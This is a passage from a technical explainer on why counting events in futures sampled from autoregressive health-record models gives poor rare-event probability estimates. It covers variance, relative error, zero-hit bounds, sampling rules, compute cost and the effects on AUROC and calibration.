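# Why counting sampled futures gives poor estimates of rare-event probabilities

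## How a generative model turns sampled futures into a probability

A generative forecasting model produces possible continuations of a known history. Given a patient's medical record, for example, it can generate a plausible next year of visits, test results and prescriptions. To estimate the probability of an event, we can run the model many times from the same starting point and count the continuations in which the event occurs. If the patient dies in 7 of 100 continuations, the estimated risk of death is 7%. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, is simple and flexible, but it works poorly for rare events because they may occur in only one or two of the continuations, or in none.

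Researchers have studied this weakness mostly in models of electronic health records, which hospitals use to log diagnoses, lab results, drugs and admissions. A health record is therefore a good example for showing how the counting works.

### A patient record as a string of tokens

The models discussed here are autoregressive, meaning they generate a sequence one token at a time and draw each token from a probability distribution conditioned on all the tokens before it. A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary. Language models use words and fragments of words as tokens, while health-record models use fragments of medical events, and someone has to decide how to divide those events.

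*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that several later systems have borrowed. Its model, ETHOS, was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. ETHOS replaces each measurement with its decile, so a systolic blood pressure of 140 enters the record as "ninth decile". It splits diagnosis and drug codes into pieces, with related codes sharing their first piece. It represents gaps in time with separate tokens and drops the original timestamps. The table applies these rules to an invented patient, a 46-year-old woman with diabetes who has just come into hospital.

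| What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed facts: sex, marital status, race, body mass index, age, start of record | six tokens; the one for age is "45–50 years" |
| Blood pressure 140/90 | "blood pressure", "Q9", "Q8" |
| 40 minutes pass | "15 min–1 h" |
| Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (code E11.65) | "E11", "65" |
| Prescription: metformin (code A10BA02) | three tokens, the first of them "A10", drugs used in diabetes |
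| 1.4 years pass | "6 months", "6 months", "6 months" |
| Admission to hospital | "admission" |

That makes 19 tokens. Real records are usually longer. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in MIMIC-IV, tokenized as in ETHOS, the median patient in the test set has 346 tokens and the longest record has 107,153. ETHOS can process at most 2,048 tokens at once. In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) tokenize records differently. They put a start token and an end token around each visit and write the gap between visits in whole days, which keeps a 7-day gap distinct from an 8-day one.

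### Sampling a future and labelling it

In training, the basic task is to predict the next token of real records. Afterwards, given the 19 tokens above, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 30% for a certain blood test, 4% for a certain drug, 0.01% for death. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the record, and runs the model again on the 20 tokens that result. The loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. What comes out is one sampled future. (Papers also call it a trajectory, timeline, rollout or simulation.)

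Since every draw follows the model's own probabilities, a whole future comes up with a probability equal to the product of its steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | history) = P(x₁ | history) × P(x₂ | history, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | history, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Counting sampled futures estimates a model's own probabilities only if the program samples from those probabilities unchanged. Developers can sharpen or flatten them with a setting called temperature, and only a temperature of 1 leaves them as they are. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) sample at temperature 1 from CoMET, a family of models they trained on the records of 118 million patients.

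Each sampled future is a long list of tokens that must be converted into a yes or no answer to the forecasting question. For death in hospital, Renc and colleagues start from the admission token and generate tokens until either a death token or a discharge token appears. The future gets a 1 if death comes first and a 0 otherwise. For readmission within 30 days, they start from the discharge token and stop at a new admission, at death, or once the time tokens add up to more than 30 days; only a new admission counts as a yes. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. T_O is the position at which the outcome token first appears, or infinity if it never does, and T_E is the position at which the time window closes. The event happens in that future if T_O < T_E.

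Checking whether an outcome occurs within a time window requires estimating elapsed time from the tokens. Each time token covers a range, so Waxler and colleagues use the geometric midpoint of that range. A "1–5 minutes" token, for example, counts as √(1 × 5), or about 2.2 minutes. An outcome can also be defined by several codes. To predict coronary bypass surgery, Pang and colleagues accept any of fourteen codes, or any of their subcodes, within 365 days.

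### The counting estimator

Sample K futures for one history and let Yᵢ be 1 if the event occurs in the i-th future and 0 if it does not. The counting estimator is the share of futures with the event:

p̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K) / K

Write p for the probability that the model itself assigns to the event, given the history. Each future contains the event with probability p, so the estimator is right on average:

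E[Yᵢ] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

E[p̂] = (p + p + … + p) / K = Kp / K = p

Statisticians call an estimator with this property unbiased. The property holds for any K, even K = 1, where the estimate is always 0 or 1 and so nearly always wrong. The errors average out only over many repetitions, but a hospital that generates one batch of futures for a patient gets a single estimate.

The program sometimes reaches its limit on generated tokens before the window closes, leaving a future unfinished. Waxler and colleagues drop a future from the count if it ends early without the event, and keep it if the event has already occurred. Pang and colleagues discard any future in which the record ends inside the window, and generate a replacement. Both repairs are sensible, but the share then matches p only if the discarded futures would have led to the event as often as the rest did. This is not a safe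 assumption for every outcome, because a patient with thousands of tokens in a few weeks is probably very sick.

The model's probability p may also differ from the true probability that the event happens to a patient with this history. Suppose the true risk is 6% and the model's p is 3%. An estimate from 20 futures might be 0%, 5% or 10%. An estimate from a million futures will be very close to 3%, which is still only half the true risk. Sampling more futures reduces the scatter around 3%, called sampling error, but not the difference between 3% and 6%, called model error. Solo and colleagues define their target as the probability under the model, and measure how efficiently different methods recover it.

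Nobody can observe a single patient's true probability of dying, because the patient either dies or does not. Researchers have to check estimates on groups, by testing whether the event happens to about one in ten of the patients whose estimate is about 10%. This check mixes the two kinds of error, as do most published scores.

### Why anyone counts

One run of a generative model gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so sampling is unnecessary for a single step. Sampling becomes useful for an event that may happen at any point over several steps. The model still determines the event's exact probability, but calculating it is harder because the event can occur in many different token sequences, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them.

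*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with a vocabulary of V tokens, calculating the exact probability of a given token n steps ahead takes on the order of Vⁿ⁻¹ terms, one for each possible sequence of earlier tokens. CoMET has a vocabulary of 7,105, so an event on the tenth step requires about 5 × 10³⁴ sequences, and a simulated year of medical care can take up to 2,000 tokens. Older models such as Markov chains avoid this growth because the next step depends only on the current state. A program can merge all the paths that reach the same state, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A modern neural network conditions each step on the whole history, so paths can't be merged, because even one different early token may change the probabilities at every later step.

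Sampling avoids the sum over every route. The program follows only K routes, and likelier ones come up more often. Boyd and colleagues treat this as the naive method and warn that its variance is typically high, but it only requires the ability to run the model forwards.

Sampled futures can also be reused. A conventional risk model predicts only the outcome that its developers trained it to predict. A pool of sampled futures can be used to estimate anything that can be computed from a list of events, including outcomes that nobody had thought of when the program generated the pool. Renc and colleagues use the same futures to estimate the probability of death in intensive care and the expected length of stay there, which they get by adding up the time tokens before discharge. Solo and colleagues estimate the probabilities of eleven outcomes, from dangerously low potassium to death, from the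 same 100 futures per patient. Waxler and colleagues tested CoMET on 78 tasks without retraining it for any of them. This flexibility explains why developers tolerate the method's noise and the computation it requires, but a remedy for the poor rare-event estimates may have to sacrifice it.

### How many futures published systems draw

Computing time grows in proportion to K, the number of sampled futures, so K stays small. When Solo and colleagues reproduced the pipeline of an earlier health-record system, generating the futures took more than 1,500 hours on A100 chips, a type of processor common in AI research.

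The most common choice is to sample 20 futures per prediction. Renc and colleagues did so in 2024, and noted that 20 repetitions give 21 possible values for the estimate (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1), which they judged enough for their purposes. Liu, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs*, also sample 20 futures to predict death in intensive care. The benchmarks in *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) use 20 as well. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses 16 in its simulator of intensive-care patients.

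Other studies sample more futures. Pang and colleagues draw 50, and they limit the computation by testing on a random 5,000 cases per task. CoMET's number varies with the question: 20 for length of hospital stay, 25 for the number of visits in a year, 40 for telling similar diseases apart, 60 for the first diagnosis of a disease within two years, and 80 for complications of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, generate the most, at least 100 for each task, with a later version of ETHOS.

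### The claim about rare events

These numbers look small for estimating the probabilities that doctors care about. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as a reason for building a model that predicts events without sampling. It explains that if an event has a small probability p, the expected number of K sampled futures that contain it is Kp, which may be very small even when K is large. Estimates of such probabilities therefore have "high variance and low sensitivity". The paper's own comparison model draws 20 futures, which it calls typical, citing the 2025 ETHOS paper, though the 20 comes from the 2024 one.

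With K = 20 sampled futures and an event probability of p = 5%, the expected number of futures containing the event is 1. With p = 0.1%, it is 0.02, or one future in the thousand sampled for fifty such patients. Even with the 60 futures CoMET uses for new diagnoses, the expected count for a patient of average risk is below 0.9, because fewer than 1.5% of patients develop any of the diseases in question. This assumes that the model's average p matches that rate.

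Here p is the model's probability that the event will happen to one particular patient, which is different from how common the event is overall. In the test data of Renc and colleagues, 2% of hospital admissions ended in death, but p may be 40% for someone who arrives in septic shock, and 20 sampled futures will then contain about eight deaths. Counting gives poor estimates for patients whose own risk is low, and for a rare event these are nearly all patients, including many who will go on to have the event.

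The variance of the counting estimator falls as an event becomes rarer, because when p is close to zero, almost every batch of futures gives an estimate of exactly zero. For rare events, the estimator has "high variance" only when the error is measured relative to p. An error of one percentage point matters little if the risk is 30%, but it is ten times as large as a risk of 0.1%.

"Low sensitivity" could mean two things. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test identifies, so the complaint would be that counting misses patients who go on to have the event. In ordinary scientific usage, an instrument is sensitive if its reading changes when the quantity it measures changes. The complaint would then be that a patient with a 0.1% risk and one with a 1% risk will usually both have the event in zero of 20 sampled futures. The two meanings require different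 measurements, and a model can do badly on one and tolerably on the other.

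## Why the relative error grows as the event becomes rarer

The counting estimator is right on average, so its trouble with rare events must come from how far single estimates scatter around p. The size of that scatter follows from the variance of one sampled future. Y equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring changes neither value, so E[Y²] = E[Y] = p, and

Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

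The program draws its K futures independently, so the variance of their sum is K times as large. Dividing the sum by K to get a share divides the variance by K²:

Var(p̂) = K × p(1 − p) / K² = p(1 − p) / K

The square root of this, √(p(1 − p)/K), is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance between an estimate and p.

In these formulas, K excludes any unfinished futures that the program drops, which can be a large share. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples 50 futures per patient from a model of intensive-care records, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per future. Only 70% of those futures reach a discharge or a death, so an estimate of the risk of dying in hospital is based on about 35 futures on average.

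### Absolute and relative error

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p falls, so the error in percentage points gets smaller as the event becomes rarer. With 20 futures, the standard deviation of the estimate is 11 percentage points when p is 50%, 2.2 points when p is 1%, and 0.7 points when p is 0.1%.

The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p:

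relative error = √(p(1 − p)/K) / p = √((1 − p)/(Kp))

The square of the relative error, (1 − p)/(Kp), is the relative variance. With K fixed, as p approaches zero, the top of this fraction approaches 1 and the bottom approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit. This happens because the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of p. If p falls by a factor of 100, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 10, so the relative error grows about tenfold.

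The table gives both measures for the numbers of futures that researchers commonly draw. A "hit" is a sampled future that contains the event. The chance of no hits is (1 − p)ᴷ, because all K futures must lack the event.

| p | K | Expected count, Kp | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Relative error, as a multiple of p | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 12% |
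| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 22 | 99.8% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 99% |

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(Kp) and the chance of no hits is close to e^(−Kp). Both depend almost entirely on the expected count, Kp, so a million samples of a one-in-a-million event should behave much like 100 samples of a one-in-a-hundred event. Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022) report an experiment that can check this in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*. They estimated the probability that the average of ten random numbers from a bell curve reaches 1.5, which is known to be 1.05 in a million. They made 1,000 estimates, each from a million samples. The standard deviation of the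 estimates was about equal to p, and more than 30% of them were zero. The row for p = 0.01 and K = 100 has the same relative error and a 37% chance of no hits. For a much rarer version of the event, with a probability of about 1.3 in ten billion, all 1,000 estimates were zero.

With p = 0.1% and K = 20, about 98% of batches contain no hits and give an estimate of 0%. Nearly all the others contain one hit and give 5%, which is fifty times p. No batch can give an estimate close to 0.1%. The relative error of 7.1 therefore does not mean that a typical estimate is off by seven times p.

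### When each measure matters

Absolute error is the right measure when the risks are large or when the decision depends on a difference of many percentage points. Lyu and colleagues followed one intensive-care patient by sampling 50 new futures every two hours and counting those in which the patient went on a ventilator within a day. The estimate was 46% one day into the stay. It stayed at or below 26% from hour 26 to hour 54, then jumped to 86% at hour 56, about two hours before staff recorded that ventilation had begun. The formula gives a standard deviation of 7 points at 46% and 5 points at 86%. Sampling error can't explain a jump of 60 points, so 50 futures were more than enough to detect it.

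The same model gave patients who neither went on a ventilator nor died an average ventilation risk of 3.8%. For a patient with exactly that p, 50 futures contain 1.9 hits on average, the relative error is 71%, and one batch in seven contains no hits. So 50 futures give a good risk estimate for a patient who is getting worse but a poor one for a patient who is probably fine.

Totals over many patients are also easier to estimate than individual risks. If 1,000 patients each have a 0.1% risk of death and we sample 20 futures for each, the 20,000 futures will contain about 20 deaths. This gives an estimate of about one expected death among the 1,000 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That may be accurate enough for planning, even though about 980 of the individual estimates are zero.

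Relative error matters when a small probability is enough to change what someone should do. Solo and colleagues give the example of chest or back pain, where a doctor has to consider aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Suppose missing a tear is 1,000 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%. With 20 futures, an estimate is either 0%, which is below that threshold, or at least 5%, which is far above it. A patient whose p is 0.5%, five times the threshold, will have no hits in about 90% of batches. In those batches the estimate is only half a percentage point too low, but the patient will go without a worthwhile scan.

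A useless method can even have a smaller absolute error than counting. A program that ignores the patient's record and always answers 0% is off by exactly p, while the counting estimator has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/K). Squaring both errors shows that the program's is smaller whenever Kp < 1 − p. With 20 futures, the program therefore has a lower average squared error than counting for every patient with a risk below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

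### How many futures a given accuracy requires

To find the K that gives a chosen relative error r, set r² equal to (1 − p)/(Kp) and solve:

K = (1 − p)/(r²p)

A relative error of 10% at p = 0.001 requires 0.999/(0.01 × 0.001) = 99,900 futures, or about 100,000. The same relative error requires 900 futures at p = 0.1, 9,900 at p = 0.01, and about a million at p = 0.0001.

Multiplying both sides by p shows that, for small p, the expected number of hits, Kp, must be about 1/r². A relative error of 50% requires about 4 hits, 10% requires about 100, and 1% requires about 10,000. A rarer event needs more futures to produce the same number of hits. The usual batches are small by this standard. With 100 futures, the relative error is 10% or less only if p is at least 50%. Even a relative error of 50% requires p to be at least 1/26 (3.8%) with 100 futures and at least 1/6 (17%) with 20.

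A relative error of 10% means that one standard deviation of the estimate is 10% of p, so about a third of estimates will miss by more than that. For 95% of estimates to fall within 10% of p, K has to be 1.96² ≈ 3.84 times as large, which at p = 0.001 means about 384,000 futures. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, state that a 1% relative margin with 95% confidence requires ten million samples when p = 0.001. That many samples only makes one standard deviation equal to 1% of p, and the 95% margin requires about 38 million. Their formula uses 1.96 where it should use 1.96².

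The factor 1.96 comes from assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is reasonable with hundreds of hits. Bai and colleagues give a bound without this assumption, using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean. Under this bound, K ≥ 1/(εδ²p) futures are enough to keep the chance of missing by more than a fraction δ of p below ε. For a 10% margin and 95% confidence at p = 0.001, that is 2 million futures. The constants in these formulas differ, but K grows as 1/p in all of them.

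An error target in percentage points is much easier to plan for, because the required number of samples does not depend on p. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) describes a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, a similar bound for quantities that stay within a fixed range. After ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, the absolute error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 samples. Wu and Kawai note that extending the approach to relative error would require a lower bound on p. Without one, a developer cannot fix K in advance for a target relative error, because the right K depends on p, which the sampled futures are meant to estimate.

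### What zero hits show

For a patient with a low risk, the most common result is no hits. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval then fails, because it takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations and calculates the standard deviation from the estimate itself. With p̂ = 0 the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the event is impossible. Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and point out that exact bounds are not hard to compute.

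An exact upper bound comes from asking how large p could be before zero hits became a surprising result. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the bound solves

(1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For small p, (1 − p)ᴷ is close to e^(−Kp), and e^(−3) is very nearly 0.05, so the bound is about 3/K. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster in their own operations. The paper states the rule for more than 30 patients, so a batch of 20 futures falls outside its range, but the approximation is still fairly good there. It gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. For 100 futures, the two figures are 3% and 2.95%.

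These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. The standard exact binomial interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For zero hits in K futures, it runs from 0% to 1 − 0.025^(1/K), which is 16.8% with 20 futures and 3.6% with 100. One hit in 20 futures gives an interval from 0.1% to 24.9%, which contains almost all of the interval for zero hits in 20, although the estimates are 5% and 0%.

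Zero hits in 20 futures is therefore good evidence that the model does not put a patient's risk at 30%, but weak evidence about whether p is 1% or 0.1%. A batch of 20 has no hits 82% of the time if the risk is 1% and 98% of the time if it is 0.1%, so the result is only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk. The ratio is 2.5 with 100 futures and more than 8,000 with 1,000, because 1,000 futures would almost certainly include a hit if the risk were 1%.

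None of these bounds covers model error, because they apply only to the model's own p.

Reporting 3/K in place of the zero gives a poor estimate, because the rule of three is a deliberately pessimistic bound. With 20 futures, a patient with no hits would get a risk of 15%, higher than the 5% for a patient with one hit or the 10% for a patient with two. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this kind of incoherence when people use the rule to compare medical interventions, and adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such probabilities.

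### Removing the zeros

A better way to avoid zeros is to add prior counts, meaning imaginary futures that express what one believed before sampling. If H of the K futures are hits, and the prior adds a imaginary hits and b imaginary misses, the estimate becomes

(H + a)/(K + a + b)

The simplest choice is a = b = 1. With 20 futures, a patient with no hits gets an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%, which is 45 times too high if the patient's p is 0.1%. The prior has to reflect how common the event is. Suppose it happens to 1% of patients and we give this knowledge the weight of 20 futures, so that a = 0.2 and b = 19.8. The estimate is then 0.5% for no hits, 3% for one hit and 5.5% for two. These risks are more believable than the raw frequencies of 0%, 5% and 10%, and none of them is zero.

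Prior counts can improve the size of the estimates, but they don't change the ranking of patients if K and the prior are the same for everyone. The estimate still depends only on H and increases with it, so a patient with two hits ranks above a patient with one, and all the patients with no hits remain tied.

The ranking can change if K or the prior differs between patients. With the 1% prior above, a patient with no hits in 20 usable futures gets 0.5%, and one with no hits in 50 gets 0.29%. These two patients are ranked by how many of their futures ran to completion, which may have nothing to do with their risk. A prior based on age or diagnosis would separate patients more sensibly, but among those with no hits, the separation would come entirely from the prior. For the rare patient with no usable futures, Lyu and colleagues use an extreme form of prior, assigning the event's rate in the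 training data.

Bai and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by using near misses. Their method applies when the event is a number crossing a limit, such as a blood level rising above a danger line. They fit a standard curve for the tail of a distribution to the most extreme samples, then use it to estimate the probability beyond the limit. In the one-in-a-million experiment, fitting the top 1,000 of the million samples cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 1.05 to 0.61 in a million. Counting would need 2.8 million samples to match that. The method needs many near misses, though, and a batch of 20 or 100 futures contains few. It also became unreliable far beyond the data, where the average estimate for the event with a probability of 1.3 in ten billion was more than four times too high.

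### Sampling until a fixed number of hits

Since accuracy depends on the number of hits, a program can choose a number of hits N in advance and keep sampling until it reaches N. The total number of futures, n, is then random. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. Mendo (2009) studies this rule in *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error* for simulations of communication systems, where engineers want to know how often a transmitted bit arrives wrong.

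The obvious estimate, N/n, is too high on average, because the program always stops on a hit. The bias is severe for small N. If the program stops at the first hit and reports 1/n, the average estimate for p = 0.1% is about 0.69%, nearly seven times too high. The unbiased estimate leaves out the final hit:

p̂ = (N − 1)/(n − 1)

For N of at least 3, its relative error is below 1/√(N − 2), whatever p is. With N = 102, the relative error is therefore under 10% for both a patient with a 20% risk and a patient with a 0.002% risk, and nobody needs to know in advance which patient has which risk. Mendo prefers to measure the average absolute error, and by that measure 65 hits are enough for 10%.

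The rule solves the planning problem, but rare events still require many futures. The average wait for one hit is 1/p futures, so the expected total is N/p. At p = 0.001 and N = 102, that is 102,000 futures, almost the same as the 99,900 that a fixed batch needs for the same accuracy. Mendo finds that the rule's average error for a rare event is only slightly larger than that of a fixed batch of the same average size, by less than 1% at N = 65. Not knowing p in advance therefore adds very little to the number of futures needed, which is almost entirely due to the event's rarity.

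This also means that most of the sampled futures are for the safest patients. Suppose that 20 patients in a ward of 1,000 have a 10% risk and the other 980 have a 0.1% risk. With N = 102, the 20 high-risk patients need about 20,000 futures in total, and the other 980 need about 100 million. If p is zero for any patient, the program never stops.

In practice a developer would limit the number of futures, and the guarantee on relative error fails for any patient whose sampling reaches that limit. Even then, by the rule of three, about 3,000 futures without a hit are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, which is all a doctor needs to know for many patients. Solo and colleagues suggest, as future work, drawing fewer futures for patients whose outcome is nearly impossible or nearly certain and using the time saved on the ambiguous cases.

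### What each future costs

The derivation of the relative error assumes only that the samples are independent and that each contains the event with probability p, so it applies whether or not the samples come from a neural network, consist of tokens or are generated in a particular order. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, each sample was the average of ten unrelated random numbers, and the errors in the estimates followed the same formula. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) estimate the probability that a simulated robot following a planned path among obstacles will collide with one when random disturbances push it off course. They also derive a relative error of about 1/√(Kp) and conclude that K must be much larger than 1/p.

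Autoregression makes the problem worse because each sample takes more computation. A laptop can draw ten million random numbers in about a second, enough for a million of Bai and colleagues' samples. An autoregressive model has to run its whole network once for every token, in order. The futures that Solo and colleagues generated from the Boston records averaged about 600 tokens, with a limit of 10,000. At 600 tokens each, the 100,000 futures needed for a 10% relative error at p = 0.001 come to 60 million tokens for one patient. In Lyu and colleagues' intensive-care model, 28.5% of futures were still unfinished after 8,192 tokens.

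Lyu and colleagues report that sampling 50 futures takes about 12 seconds per patient on one H200, a high-end AI chip, which they say is fast enough for a hospital to refresh its forecasts every few hours. At the same rate, 100,000 futures would take 6.7 hours for a single patient. The 8,947 intensive-care stays in their validation data took 29.8 hours with 50 futures each, and would take almost seven years with 100,000.

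Better software speeds up generation by a constant factor. When Solo and colleagues ran an earlier system's original code on eight A100 chips, it produced 22,395 futures in an hour, so 100,000 futures would take about 36 chip-hours. They made generation about nine times as fast, chiefly by storing the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step. That reduces the computation to about 4 chip-hours per patient. Because the futures are independent, a hospital could also divide them among many chips. This would shorten the wait but leave the total computation unchanged, and each future would still have to be generated one token at a time.

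## What low sensitivity means and which accuracy scores reveal it

Chandak and colleagues criticized counted estimates for "low sensitivity" as well as high variance. Low sensitivity can mean that the estimates move in coarse steps, that they often stay the same when the risk changes, or that they lead a hospital to miss patients who go on to have the event. These faults don't always occur together, and an accuracy score can reveal one but not another.

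### Coarse steps, unresponsive estimates and missed patients

With K futures, every estimate is a multiple of 1/K, so neighbouring estimates are 5 percentage points apart with 20 futures and 1 point apart with 100. Waxler and colleagues call this the quantization of predictions. It does little harm if half the patients have a risk of 5% and the other half 60%. But for a rare event, almost every patient's risk lies between the two lowest possible estimates, 0 and 1/K. Solo and colleagues point out that patients with very different risks then share two scores.

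Coarse steps are not the same fault as a failure to respond to differences in risk. On average, the counting estimator responds perfectly: if p rises from 0.1% to 1%, so does the mean of many estimates. A single estimate usually stays at zero. It leaves zero only if at least one future contains the event, and the chance of that is

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With 20 futures, the chance that at least one contains the event is 2% for a patient with a 0.1% risk, 18% for a 1% risk, 64% for a 5% risk and 88% for a 10% risk.

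Rounding the exact p to the nearest 5% would give steps of the same size as counting with 20 futures, but a patient with a 1% risk would always get 0%, and one with a 6% risk would always get a lower estimate than one with a 14% risk. Counting often fails to give the 6% patient the lower estimate, but it sometimes gives the 1% patient a hit, so it preserves some information that rounding would lose.

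Sensitivity in the medical sense, also called the true positive rate, depends on both the estimates and the threshold for flagging patients. When Waxler and colleagues tested whether CoMET could suggest diagnoses early, they used 40 futures and flagged patients with an estimated risk of at least 10%, so a flag requires at least four hits if all the futures are usable. By the binomial formula, a patient with a true risk of exactly 10% is flagged 58% of the time, compared with 97% for a patient at 20% and 14% for a patient at 5%. Exact probabilities would always flag the first two patients and never the third. At this threshold, counting mainly causes errors for patients whose risk is near 10%. With a much lower threshold, such as the 0.1% for aortic dissection, counting with 20 futures misses most patients whose risk is only a few times the threshold.

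Exact probabilities can also give a low true positive rate. If most strokes happen to people with ordinary risk, a list of the highest-risk patients will miss most strokes.

### A tenfold difference in risk

Solo and colleagues work out how often counting can tell two unequal patients apart. One patient has a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average for the event, and the other has a risk of 1 in 1,000. The program samples 100 futures for each. The higher-risk patient gets the higher estimate if their futures contain more hits, and the probability of this is a sum over every possible count j for the lower-risk patient:

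P(higher-risk patient scores higher) = Σⱼ P(lower-risk patient has j hits) × P(higher-risk patient has more than j hits) = 0.0943

Almost all of the sum comes from the j = 0 term. The lower-risk patient has no hits 99% of the time, and the higher-risk patient has at least one hit 9.5% of the time.

In the other 90.6% of comparisons, the problem is almost always a tie. The two patients get the same estimate in 89.7% of all comparisons, nearly always zero, and the lower-risk patient gets the higher estimate in only 0.9%. When the estimates differ, they put the patients in the right order about ten times out of eleven.

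The usual measure of how well scores separate two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counted as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If we apply the same rule to the two patients, treating the higher-risk one as the case to find, the result is

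0.0943 + 0.8967/2 = 0.543

This is barely better than tossing a coin, although exact probabilities would rank the pair correctly every time and score 1.

AUROC compares people who had the event with people who did not, so even exact probabilities score below 1. Suppose half of a large population has a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other half has a risk of 1 in 10,000. One event in eleven happens to someone in the lower-risk half, and many people in the higher-risk half have no event. Exact probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.70, while estimates from counting events in 100 sampled futures per person would have an AUROC of 0.52. Someone who saw only the 0.52 might conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about who is at risk.

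### Misleading estimates from a perfect model

Estimates are calibrated if they match how often the event happens. For example, about 5% of patients with an estimate of 5% have the event. Counting sampled futures can make estimates miscalibrated even if the model's own probabilities are exactly right.

In an example population of 100,000 people, 99% have a risk of 0.05% and 1% have a risk of 5%. The model assigns each person the correct risk, so there is no model error. The program samples 20 futures for each person. The table shows the average result, with counts of people rounded to whole numbers.

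| Hits in 20 futures | Estimate | Low-risk people | High-risk people | Their average true risk | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98,015 | 358 | 0.07% | 67 |
| 1 | 5% | 981 | 377 | 1.4% | 19 |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 189 | 4.9% | 9 |
| 3 or more | 15% or more | 0 | 75 | 5.0% | 4 |

People with one hit get an estimate of 5%, but their average risk is 1.4%. Most of them belong to the low-risk group because it is 99 times as large, even though each member is unlikely to get a hit. About 269 people get an estimate of 10% or more, although nobody's risk is above 5%. In the high-risk group, 36% of people have no hits and get an estimate of zero. Across both groups, two-thirds of all events happen to people with an estimate of zero.

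An unbiased estimator can be miscalibrated because unbiasedness and calibration average over different groups. Unbiasedness means that estimates average 5% among people whose risk p is 5%, while calibration means that risks average 5% among people whose estimate is 5%. Grouping people by their estimates also groups them partly by sampling error, so high estimates tend to be too high, and estimates of zero are always too low unless the event is impossible.

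The size of the distortion depends on how much the risks vary compared with the sampling error. The variance of the estimates across a population is the variance of p plus the average sampling variance, so the share of it that reflects real differences in risk is

Var(p) / (Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)/K)

In the example, this share is one-third. With the same 20 futures, it would be 81% if half the patients had a 5% risk and half had a 40% risk. Counting can therefore produce well-calibrated estimates in a hospital ward where many patients are in real danger and poor ones in the general population. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) comes from a Japanese hospital, which is the more favourable setting. It reports that counted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies for eight hospital outcomes, most of them infrequent.

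A developer can correct the averages by replacing each estimate with the event rate among earlier patients who had the same number of hits. Anyone with one hit would then get 1.4%, and anyone with none would get 0.07%. Using the prior counts described earlier has much the same effect. Neither method can be used to identify the 358 high-risk people among the 98,373 with no hits.

### Checking calibration when most estimates are zero

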